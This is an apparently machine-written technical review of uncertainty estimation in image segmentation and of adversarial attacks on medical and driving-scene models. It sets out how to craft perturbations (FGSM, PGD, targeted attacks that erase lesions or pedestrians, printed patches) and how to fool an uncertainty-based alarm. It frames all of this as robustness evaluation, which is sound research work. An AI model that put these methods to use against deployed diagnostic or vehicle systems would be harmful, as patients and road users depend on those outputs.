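# Uncertainty-aware image segmentation under adversarial attack in medical and sensor imaging

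## What does a segmentation model output, and what does its uncertainty mean?

Image segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image, or to every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) of a scan. Doctors use it to outline organs and tumours when they measure growth, plan surgery or judge a treatment. In a car, it separates road from pavement and people from parked vehicles. Deep neural networks now do most of this work, and many can also produce an uncertainty map, a second image that is bright where the labels are likely to be wrong. The network computes both outputs from the input image, so small deliberate changes to that image, known as an adversarial attack, can corrupt either one. Researchers on uncertainty-aware segmentation study when the map still gives a usable warning under attack and how to make it more dependable.

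### From image to label map

For both medical and sensor images, a segmentation network computes one number per class at each pixel and converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The label map then shows the most probable class at each pixel. In a brain MRI slice with the classes "tumour" and "healthy tissue", a pixel deep inside the tumour might get 0.95 for tumour and 0.05 for healthy tissue. In a frame from a car's camera, with classes such as road, sidewalk, person, car and vegetation, a pixel at the edge of a pedestrian's shoe might get 0.55 for person, 0.30 for road and 0.15 for sidewalk. The label map shows only "tumour" for the first pixel and "person" for the second, so it doesn't show that the second label was much less certain.

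Most medical work still builds on an architecture that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, designed for microscope images. Its first half, the encoder, applies small sliding filters and repeatedly halves the resolution, doubling the number of features it computes at each position. By the end, each position summarises a wide neighbourhood, which helps to identify what is there but blurs where exactly it is. The second half, the decoder, restores the resolution step by step. At every step it also takes in a copy of the encoder's features from the same level, and these copies still hold the fine detail. A last layer turns the 64 features at each pixel into one activation a(k) for each class k, and the softmax function turns activations into probabilities:

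p(k) = exp(a(k)) / Σ exp(a(j)), summed over all classes j.

Activations of 3 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue give the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in the example. During training, a loss called cross-entropy penalises the network wherever it gives the annotated class a low probability.

The design needs little data, and Ronneberger and colleagues trained it on sets of 20 to 35 annotated images, which they expanded with random elastic deformations. Others soon used it outside medicine, and *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020) lists road extraction among its uses. Because the encoder makes each pixel's probabilities depend on a wide neighbourhood, an attack that changes one part of the image can alter labels in another.

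### Measuring overlap

To score a label map, researchers compare it with a reference that a human expert has drawn. The Dice score measures the overlap of the two regions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, write it as

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that both regions contain, FP those only in the prediction and FN those only in the reference. Suppose the reference tumour covers 100 pixels, the prediction covers 90, and 80 of them coincide. Then TP is 80, FP is 10 and FN is 20, and the Dice score is 160/190, or 0.84. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared pixels by all pixels in either region, here 80/110, or 0.73. The two always rank a pair of predictions for the same region in the same order. Work on driving scenes usually reports mIoU, the mean of the IoU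 over all classes.

Overlap scores penalize the same boundary error more heavily on small objects. Shifting a prediction sideways by one pixel lowers the Dice score to 0.90 for a 10 by 10 pixel square, but to 0.67 for a 3 by 3 pixel square. Medical papers therefore often add a boundary distance. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) takes the distance from each point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other, and reports the value that 95% of these distances do not exceed. Leaving out the top 5% keeps a few stray pixels from determining the result. Software packages differ on whether they pool the two directions or take the larger of the two percentiles. Both shifted squares have an HD95 of one pixel.

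None of these numbers measures uncertainty. Ziaee and Ovens (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* that a model can segment accurately and still be overconfident in the regions it gets wrong.

### Entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of a pixel's uncertainty is predictive entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes c.

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, and its maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for two classes and ln 10 ≈ 2.303 for ten.

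A pixel can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous there, as at a blurred tumour edge. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have seen too little of the relevant kind of data, say a rare lesion type, and then the uncertainty is epistemic. Predictive entropy mixes the two. To pull them apart one needs several models, or several random variants of one model, that all label the same pixel. Averaging their probabilities and taking the entropy of the average gives the total. Taking each model's entropy first and averaging afterwards gives the expected entropy, which stands for the aleatoric part. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, and it stands for the epistemic part:

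total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

A worked case with two models shows what the split adds. The entries are in nats.

| Tumour probability from the two models | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

In the top row, the two models predict opposite classes with near certainty, so most of the entropy is mutual information (rounding explains the discrepancy in the last digit). In the middle row, both models assign the pixel a probability of 0.5, so all of the entropy is aleatoric. The average probability is 0.5 in both rows, so a map of total entropy would show them identically.

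Suppose the pixel in the bottom row is healthy tissue. Both models are then wrong in the same way, so the mutual information is zero, and the total uncertainty is also low. The formula measures only how much the trained models disagree with each other, not whether they are right or whether other models would disagree. With a single model, the epistemic term is zero by construction, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes for its own baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a "modeling convention" because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the input features. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites work in which the epistemic term shrank as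 model capacity grew, even though the gaps in the training data remained.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the textbook description of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, and the mutual-information formula cannot both hold in general. The proof constructs a case with 0.693 nats of mutual information that no amount of further data from the same source reduces, although one observation of a different kind removes all of it. As a loose analogy, suppose a new scanner adds a bright ring to every image. A thousand more scans from that machine may not show whether the ring is tissue or artefact, but one scan from another machine would.

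Some critics would replace the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits variance instead of entropy, partly because mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. For the models at 0.95 and 0.05, the variance split gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.2025 is epistemic, so the two methods lead to much the same conclusion about this pixel. Changing the formula also doesn't help with the bottom row of the table, where the models agree. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more mildly that the entropy-based quantities can be poor estimates of what people use them to measure, but can still help in choosing which data to label next.

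*ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty works in practice. If the theory holds, expected entropy should be high where human raters disagree, and mutual information should be high on images unlike the training data. The two measures largely behaved that way on synthetic spheres and cubes with blurred borders and simulated raters. On lung nodules in CT scans, each outlined by four raters, mutual information often followed the raters' disagreement too, and expected entropy had no clear advantage. On street scenes, where the team had randomly swapped some class labels in the training data to create ambiguity, expected entropy generally did better, but its advantage varied greatly between types of model. Mutual information detected unfamiliar images better on all the datasets. It therefore seems fair to use mutual information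 as a rough sign of unfamiliar input, but unsafe to assume that an "aleatoric" map shows true ambiguity without checking it against several raters.

### Where the uncertainty map comes from

Monte Carlo dropout is the way to get several predictions from one network that needs the least computation. Dropout switches off random units during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user leaves it on afterwards, runs the same image through the network perhaps 20 times, and computes the entropy or variance of the predictions at each pixel. All the variants share one set of trained weights, so they tend to make similar mistakes. In two of the fetal brain scans that Wang and colleagues show, dropout gave high uncertainty along the border of the segmentation but low uncertainty inside large regions that the network had labelled wrongly.

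Entropy maps in two papers can also measure quite different things, depending on how each paper calculates entropy. Wang and colleagues compute it from the labels each run produces, not from the averaged probabilities. If all 20 runs give a pixel a brain probability of 0.6, all 20 label it "brain" and its entropy is zero, whereas averaging the probabilities first would give 0.673 nats.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting points. These networks reach more varied solutions than dropout variants do. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles as the de facto standard for quality, but caution that their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. Five networks need five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage, which is a serious concern for large 3D scans.

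Test-time augmentation varies the image and keeps the network fixed. It flips, rotates or rescales the input, or adds noise, then segments each version and maps the results back to the original position. Pixels whose label changes between versions count as uncertain. The method works with any trained model, but researchers disagree about what it measures. Wang and colleagues present it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues found that its mutual information behaved much like that of ensembles and dropout, and concluded that it suits epistemic uncertainty better. Their experiment tests the question more directly, since Wang's team compared uncertainty with segmentation error and had no independent raters for comparison. Ziaee and Ovens still describe the method as capturing mainly data uncertainty.

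Methods that score each pixel separately can show that a whole region is doubtful, but not that each expert would include either all of it or none of it. The Probabilistic U-Net (Kohl et al., 2018) can represent this kind of disagreement because it adds a random code to the U-Net's features. Each draw of the code yields one complete, coherent segmentation, and many draws approximate the range of segmentations that a panel of raters would produce. The spread of these draws gives the uncertainty map, which reflects the ambiguity that the model learned from its annotations and so provides little information about images from outside the training data.

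Evidential networks need a single pass. For each pixel, they output the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible probability vectors. The expected probability of class i is α(i) divided by the sum of all the α, and the uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by that same sum. With two classes, parameters of 10 and 10 give each class a probability of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, because there is plenty of evidence for an even split. Parameters of 1 and 1 give the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 1, because there is no evidence either way. An uncertainty map should distinguish these cases, but the network has to learn when to report low evidence, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the basic version tends to be overconfident on inputs far from its training data.

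For medical images, Ziaee and Ovens find no uncertainty method that is best everywhere. Their survey, published in July 2026, mainly covers work from 2021 to February 2025. Ensembles and combinations of methods commonly give the strongest estimates but need the most computation, while single-pass methods suit tasks such as surgical guidance, where time is short. Ziaee and Ovens warn against comparing published scores because the studies use different datasets, architectures and metrics. Large pretrained models such as the Segment Anything Model, the newest group in the survey, have an additional source of uncertainty because they depend on a user's prompt, given as a point or a box. A slightly different box can produce a different outline of the same organ.

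### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the pixels it labels with confidence 0.8 should be labeled correctly. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the pixels into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pixels.

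In segmentation, this average can hide large errors in small regions. For example, suppose an image has 900 easy background pixels with confidence 0.99, of which 99% are correct, and 100 pixels along a tumour's edge with confidence 0.90, of which 60% are correct. The calibration error is only 0.03, but at the edge, where a surgeon would look, confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 percentage points. Calibration is also specific to a particular population of images. A user can correct overconfidence after training by rescaling the activations using a held-out set, but Gillis and Trappenberg stress that a model calibrated on familiar data can remain confidently wrong when the data change. A deliberately altered image is an extreme case of such a change.

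### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Papers on segmentation use "adversarial" in two senses. In security research, the adversary is an attacker, a person or program that alters a trained model's input to make the model err. The altered image is an adversarial example, and adversarial training means training the model on such examples.

In generative modelling, the adversary is a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the segmentation network's label maps from those drawn by an expert. The segmentation network learns to produce maps that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), and the studies that Ziaee and Ovens list include a GAN-based U-Net for brain tumours. This process does not require anyone to tamper with an input image. The discriminator influences the segmentation network's weights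 during training and is usually not used afterwards.

Some authors also call this second procedure "adversarial training", so a paper's title alone may not show which procedure it uses. The difference matters in practice because a discriminator rewards label maps that look like an expert's, and a tumour outline can look plausible but be in the wrong place.

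## How do small changes to an image mislead a segmentation model?

Training a segmentation network involves computing how the loss depends on the network's weights and changing the weights to lower it. An attacker can use the same method to corrupt a segmentation by keeping the weights fixed, computing how the loss depends on the image, and changing the image to raise the loss. In the simplest case, called a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's parameters.

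### A single step

The loss for a whole image is usually the average of the losses at its pixels. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, write it as

L = (1/N) Σ L(z), summed over all N pixels z,

where L(z) is generally the cross-entropy at pixel z. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed for image classifiers in 2014, raises this average in one step. The attacker runs the image x through the network, computes L, and takes its derivative with respect to every pixel value. Where the derivative is positive, the attacker adds a small amount ε to the pixel value, and where it is negative, subtracts ε:

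x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. With ε = 8/255, a value can move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

A toy network with a single layer shows why so little can be enough. Suppose it has only the classes tumour and healthy tissue, and computes one number per pixel, the logit, with a 3 by 3 linear filter whose weights are all +5 or −5. The tumour probability is 1/(1 + exp(−logit)), so a logit of 0.8 gives 0.69. To lower the logit, FGSM reduces the inputs that have positive weights by 8/255 and raises the ones that have negative weights by 8/255. All nine contributions then push the same way, and the logit falls by

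9 × 5 × 8/255 ≈ 1.41.

The logit ends at −0.61, the probability drops to 0.35, and the label changes to healthy tissue. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the logit by only about 0.47.

The pixel's entropy rises only slightly, from 0.62 nats when the label was right to 0.65 nats now that it is wrong. At twice the perturbation budget, the tumour probability would be 0.12 and the entropy 0.36 nats, so the wrong label would look more certain than the right one did. An attacker can also target the entropy directly by using it in place of the loss.

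### Many small steps

In the toy network, one step finds the worst possible change because the filter is linear. In a deep network the derivatives change as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the derivatives after each one:

1. Start from the image plus a little random noise that stays within the budget.
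2. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Set any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Repeat, usually for 20 to 40 steps, and if time allows start again from different noise.

With a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the allowed range in four steps, and the remaining steps can correct the direction. Papers differ in which attack they call PGD. Maag and Fischer distinguish PGD from "iterative FGSM" by its random start, whereas *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) describes PGD as following the gradient itself and not just its sign.

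### One perturbation for many pixels

An attacker may have hundreds of thousands of labels to change in a segmentation, compared with one in a classifier's output. Neighbouring pixels depend on overlapping parts of the image, so one perturbation has to work for all the labels at once.

Suppose that the pixel in the example, A, has a right-hand neighbour, B, whose logit is also 0.8. The same filter computes both logits, shifted by one column, so A and B share six of their nine inputs. If the filter's three columns have weights of +5, −5 and +5, each shared input has a positive weight for one pixel and a negative weight for the other, so changing it to lower A's logit raises B's. The derivatives of the average loss with respect to the six shared inputs therefore cancel to zero, and FGSM changes only the inputs that A and B don't share. Each logit falls by 0.47, and both pixels keep the label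 tumour, with a probability of 0.58.

But if the loss gives A even slightly more weight than B, the attack changes all the shared inputs in the direction that lowers A's logit. A's label flips, while B's logit rises from 0.8 to 1.27. The attacker can therefore flip whichever pixel the loss weights more, but not both.

### Attacks designed for segmentation

An attack that maximizes the plain average of the pixels' cross-entropy losses gives too much weight to pixels the model already gets wrong. The derivative of a pixel's loss with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This size is 0.01 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.99, but 0.99 for a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01. Much of the perturbation therefore goes into increasing the loss on pixels that are already wrong. Most attacks written specifically for segmentation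 change these weights.

*Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) credits Xie and colleagues with the first adversarial examples for semantic segmentation. At each step, their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), targets only the pixels that the network still labels correctly. SegPGD also concentrates on correctly labeled pixels at first, but gradually gives more weight to the mislabeled ones so that they don't become correct again while the attack changes others. CosPGD weights pixels on a continuous scale, giving a pixel more weight the closer its predicted probabilities are to the correct label.

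ALMA prox searches for the smallest perturbation that makes nearly all the pixels wrong, rather than doing as much damage as possible within a fixed size limit. In Maag and Fischer's tests, it took about 65 seconds per street image on one network, compared with 3 seconds for iterative FGSM.

Maag and Fischer's own attack uses the model's uncertainty to weight each pixel's loss. One version multiplies the loss by exp(H), where H is the predictive entropy. A pixel with no uncertainty has a weight of 1, and a pixel split evenly between two classes has a weight of 2, so the attack concentrates on pixels whose labels are close to flipping. A second version ignores uncertainty on correct pixels and drops any pixel that is already wrong with a confidence of at least 75%. They added both versions to existing attacks and ran them on four networks, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and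 everyday photographs from Pascal VOC.

Dropping already misclassified pixels from the loss worked better than weighting pixels by entropy, and combining the two gave no further gain. The new loss raised the share of wrong pixels under PGD by up to 62.5 percentage points. Unweighted PGD did poorly on Cityscapes because it often either gave the whole image one wrong class or changed only a few pixels. With the new loss, iterative FGSM at a budget of 16/255 came close to the results of ALMA prox in 3 to 5% of the running time.

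The share of pixels a model gets wrong mostly reflects the large regions of an image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi et al. (2024) found that small objects are often easier to attack, even in models that still segment large objects well under attack. They also found that different models fail under different attacks, so one attack is rarely enough to judge a model.

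### Plausible errors, patches and universal patterns

An attack that makes every pixel wrong is easy to notice because the label map looks broken. A targeted attack can produce a plausible label map instead. The attacker chooses a false label map and changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss for that map. To remove pedestrians from a street scene, for example, the attacker takes the network's own label map, replaces the pedestrian pixels with the nearest other class, such as road, and keeps the other labels. Maag and colleagues call this the dynamic nearest neighbour method. A similar attack on a scan could erase a lesion from the label map and leave the organs around it intact.

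A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern, computed in advance from many images, that misleads the network when added to a new image. The attacker needs no extra computation for each new image, so the attack can run in real time on a video feed. A patch attack changes only a small rectangle of the image, with no tight limit on how much the pixels inside it change, and it can spoil labels far outside that rectangle. Some attackers optimise the patch over many angles and viewpoints so that it can also work when printed and placed in front of a camera.

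### Evidence from medical scans

Early experiments showed that attacks designed for image classification also work on medical segmentation. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) attacked a 3D U-Net that outlined brain tumours in MRI. The dataset held scans of 283 people, with 20% kept for testing, and the attacks could change each voxel by up to 5% of the maximum intensity. One FGSM step cut the Dice score for the whole tumour by 26.7%, and ten smaller steps cut it by 47.5%. For the part of the tumour that takes up contrast agent, ten steps cut the Dice score by 65.6%.

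The choice of loss for the attack matters in medical images too. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, applied FGSM to four variants of U-Net on abdominal MRI slices. All four were trained with a mix of Dice and focal loss (a cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy pixels). Attacking with the training loss reduced the simplest variant's Dice score from 0.75 to 0.58, but attacking with plain cross-entropy reduced it to 0.41. Cross-entropy also lowered the other three variants' scores more, so a developer who attacks a model only with its training loss may underestimate how vulnerable it is.

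Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) made the broadest medical comparison from this period in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They trained six 3D networks from scratch on each of four datasets. Two were convolutional (UNet and SegResNet), two used transformers, which relate distant parts of a scan to each other (UNETR and SwinUNETR), and two used Mamba layers, a newer design that does this with less computation. The pixel attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the iterative ones ran for 20 steps.

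They also ran VAFA, a frequency-domain attack from *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023). VAFA divides a scan into blocks of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels, expresses each block as a sum of waves, from smooth to rapidly varying, and rounds the strengths of those waves in the way that does the most harm. The table shows the average fall in Dice score (on a scale from 0 to 100) across the six networks. Without an attack, the networks scored between 71 and 90.

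| Dataset | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | CosPGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs, CT) | 0.7 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| AbdomenCT-1k (abdominal organs, CT) | 1.3 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 58.7 |
| ACDC (heart, MRI) | 1.3 | 28.2 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 33.0 |
| Hecktor (head and neck tumours, CT/PET) | 2.3 | 26.8 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 26.7 |

Random noise had almost no effect, as the toy example suggests. CosPGD did no better than PGD, despite its pixel weights. A likely reason is that all the attacks in the benchmark minimised the Dice score instead of raising the average cross-entropy, and the Dice score already gives little weight to pixels that are confidently wrong.

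VAFA's figures are harder to compare with PGD's, because VAFA limits the amount of rounding rather than the change to each voxel, so the two attacks don't work under the same limit. Malik and colleagues measured how similar the altered scans looked to the originals. VAFA's scans generally looked closer than those from the pixel attacks, except on the heart scans.

Although their abstract calls the Mamba networks the most vulnerable, SegResNet had the largest average fall in the white-box results, at 47.0 points, and UNETR the smallest, at 34.2. Part of UNETR's advantage comes from its lower starting score. On the heart scans, PGD took 69.2 points from SegResNet and 54.1 from UNETR, but SegResNet had started 13 points higher, and it ended at 20.4 while UNETR ended at 22.3. UNETR did hold up better on the abdominal scans in BTCV, where it scored 48.0 under PGD, compared with 20.1 for SegResNet.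 UNETR's advantage depends on the kind of scan, so it would be unwise to choose an architecture for its robustness on this evidence.

An attacker who can't see the target model can compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. On BTCV, PGD perturbations made for the UNet lowered the UNet's own score by 43.7 points but lowered the other five networks' scores by only 1.3 on average, hardly more than random noise did. VAFA perturbations lowered the other five networks' scores by 43.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute most of VAFA's effect to the smooth, low-frequency part of the change, which may alter features that many networks use. But every attack transferred weakly on the tumour scans, where VAFA lowered the other networks' scores by 8.4 points and FGSM by 12.7.

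Transfer on BTCV also depended heavily on how much VAFA could round off. When Malik et al. lowered the limit from 30 to 20 in an appendix test, the loss that UNet perturbations caused in SegResNet shrank from 46 points to 11. All the networks had also learned from the same scans, so an attacker without the hospital's training data would probably have less success.

### Promptable medical models

Many newer medical tools adapt the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which relies on the user's prompt. MedSAM is the best-known adaptation. According to *RobustMedSAM* (2026), MedSAM's developers fine-tuned SAM on 1.57 million pairs of medical images and masks from more than ten kinds of imaging. These models first process the image in a large encoder and then combine the result with the prompt, so an attacker can interfere at either stage.

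*BREPS* (2026) keeps the image unchanged and varies the prompt, searching for boxes around the object that make the outline better or worse. Over three medical datasets, MedSAM's average overlap score was 61.5 with a tight box and 52.4 with the worst box the search found. The largest version of the original SAM fell from 62.2 to 45.5 on the same data. Medical fine-tuning seems to have made the model less sensitive to the box, but a loss of nine points is still considerable.

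Other researchers attack the encoder. If the altered image produces very different internal features, the outline will be wrong whichever prompt the user gives. *Robust SAM* (2025) describes an attack on SAM and its successor SAM 2 that carries over between types of prompt. Since SAM's weights are public, an attacker might use them to prepare an attack on a medical model derived from SAM. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) cautions that earlier encoder attacks were not guaranteed to transfer to derived models and that hardly anyone had verified that they did. Malik and colleagues found that pixel attacks made on their six networks did not transfer to SAM-Med3D, a promptable model for 3D scans, and that VAFA harmed SAM-Med3D less than it harmed the smaller networks. They credit the model's large training set. But they never attacked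 SAM-Med3D directly, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has its weights.

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, Budathoki and Dhakal (2025) fine-tuned CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes a text prompt, on three kinds of medical image and then attacked its input pixels directly. The table shows Dice scores at a perturbation budget of 0.03, which is close to 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

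| Images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, endoscopy | 88.8 | 67.6 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions, photographs | 92.3 | 80.2 | 90.4 |
| Heart, ultrasound | 89.9 | 73.3 | 34.2 |

The ultrasound result is alarming, but the polyp and skin results are suspicious. PGD takes forty steps and FGSM takes one, so PGD should do at least as much damage, yet it did less on polyps and skin. On polyps, PGD also did less damage at a budget of 0.03 than at 0.01, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. Poorly chosen step sizes could explain this, as could gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks miss errors that exist. The PGD scores for polyps and skin are therefore best read as upper limits on how well the model would do against a competent attacker. Budathoki and Dhakal also looked for a universal perturbation and did not find one.

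*MedFM-Robust* (2026) measures how image degradation affects MedSAM at five levels of severity. Such tests matter for everyday use, but a good result is not evidence that a model can resist attack. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, random noise barely affected the networks, while PGD cut their scores by at least half.

### Are medical images easier to attack than natural ones?

Wang and Xu repeat the claim that medical images are more vulnerable than natural images, as do Budathoki and Dhakal. Both papers cite a 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues. That paper studied classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. To test whether its conclusion holds for segmentation, one would have to train the same architecture on similar amounts of medical and natural image data, then attack both models with the same budget and number of steps. None of the segmentation experiments above does this.

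The claim may hold in some cases, because medical datasets are often small and organ borders are often blurred, which leaves many pixels close to a change of label. Budathoki and Dhakal suggest another reason for their ultrasound result. They argue that an attack that spoils one channel of a colour image leaves information in the other two. This argument is unconvincing for a white-box attack, which changes all three channels at once. In the toy example, three channels with similar weights would give the attacker 27 inputs to change instead of nine, and the logit would fall three times as far.

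Street scenes and photographs were also vulnerable in Maag and Fischer's tests, where the strongest attacks made over 99% of the pixels wrong. The effect of an attack also varies greatly between types of medical image. The same attack lowered UNETR's score by 24.5 points on abdominal CT and 54.1 on heart MRI. The general claim remains unproven for segmentation, and a hospital would learn more from attacking its own model on the kind of scan it uses.

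## When can a robustness or uncertainty result be trusted?

A model may withstand an attack only because the attack was poor, so a robustness score measured by attacks is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. An uncertainty score averaged over many pixels or images can also look good even when the model gives no warning in the one region that matters.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a defect that makes the derivative of the loss useless for finding a model's errors but leaves the errors in place.

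Scaling the toy network's logits is enough to hide its vulnerability from FGSM. The tumour pixel had a logit of 0.8, and one FGSM step moved it to −0.61 and flipped the label. If a developer multiplies every logit by 100, all the labels stay the same, but the tumour probability p is now so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The derivative of the loss has size 1 − p, so it is computed as zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The old perturbation would still flip the label, moving the logit from 80 to −61, but FGSM can no longer find it. The pixel's entropy is also practically zero, so the model looks both robust and certain.

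Real cases are harder to spot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in each defence's paper. Some of the defences included a step with no usable derivative, some used randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the derivative vanished or exploded. Attackers can get around each of these obstacles. For example, if a denoising step barely changes the image, the attacker runs it as usual but computes the derivative as if the step weren't there.

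Athalye's team also listed five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random search within the budget finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

In each case, the attack does worse than it logically should. The CLIPSeg polyp results in the previous section show the first and last of these signs.

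### Testing a random model

Randomness is the cause that matters most here, because Monte Carlo dropout gives a different derivative on every run, as does test-time augmentation with random transformations. Suppose the true derivative at some pixel is 1 and dropout adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single run then gets the sign right only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 runs reduces the noise to 1, and the sign is right 84% of the time. Athalye and his co-authors use this averaging, called expectation over transformation (EOT), at every step of an attack:

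gradient ≈ (1/T) Σ ∇L(f(x, z), y), summed over T random draws z.

Leaving out gradient averaging can reverse a result. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) compares two adversarially trained versions of an image classifier, one plain and one that adds random noise to its weights on every run. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, the plain version kept an accuracy of 50.9% and the noisy one 60.6%. When the gradients were averaged over 25 samples, the noisy version fell to 44.5%, below the plain one. The noisy version had shown none of the checklist's five signs of gradient masking. So a sign from the list is good evidence of masking, but the absence of all five doesn't rule it out, and Popovic and colleagues caution that even averaging may not expose every case. Their experiments use classifiers, but random units disturb the gradients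 of a segmentation network in the same way.

An adaptive test also has to attack the quantity the user will see. If a hospital averages the probabilities from 20 dropout runs, the attack should raise the loss of that averaged prediction, not the average loss of the runs. Suppose two runs assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a pixel's correct class. With respect to the logits, the average loss gives the second run nine times the weight of the first, although the second run is already wrong. The loss of the averaged probability weights them equally. The tester should then score the attacked image with new random draws, since an attack can overfit to the draws used to build it.

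If the paper presents the uncertainty map as a safeguard, the attack must target the map as well. One way is to maximise

L(x′) − λ · U(x′),

where L is the segmentation loss on the altered image x′, U is the uncertainty score that the user monitors, and λ sets the balance. With λ too small the attack sets off the alarm, and with λ too large it leaves the labels intact, so the tester has to try several values. The number to report is the share of images on which the attack ruins the segmentation and also keeps U below the threshold for human review. Halmosi et al. decline to count detectors as hard defences for this reason: an attacker can construct inputs that mislead several models or tasks at once. Such tests are expensive. Forty steps with 25 samples each take 1,000 forward and backward passes per image.

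### Two re-evaluations of "robust" models

Even without masking, a model can look robust because the attack used an unsuitable loss or too few steps. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, built a stronger test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), from three attacks with different losses:

- Masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that are already wrong.
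- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the size of its class in the training data. Small classes then count as much as large ones, which lowers the mIoU.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions, has a derivative that fades to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong.

Each attack runs for 300 steps. The first 90 use twice the permitted budget, the next 90 use 1.5 times the budget, and the last 120 use the permitted budget. Starting with a larger budget helps keep the search from getting stuck. SEA keeps the most damaging result for each image.

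The table gives the percentage of pixels that two models still labelled correctly on photographs from Pascal VOC. One model was trained with DDC-AT, an early method for adversarial training of segmentation models. The other is the team's own model, whose encoder was initialized from a classifier that already resisted attacks.

| Model and budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 2/255 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
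| DDC-AT, 8/255 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Team's own model, 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Team's own model, 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| Team's own model, 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

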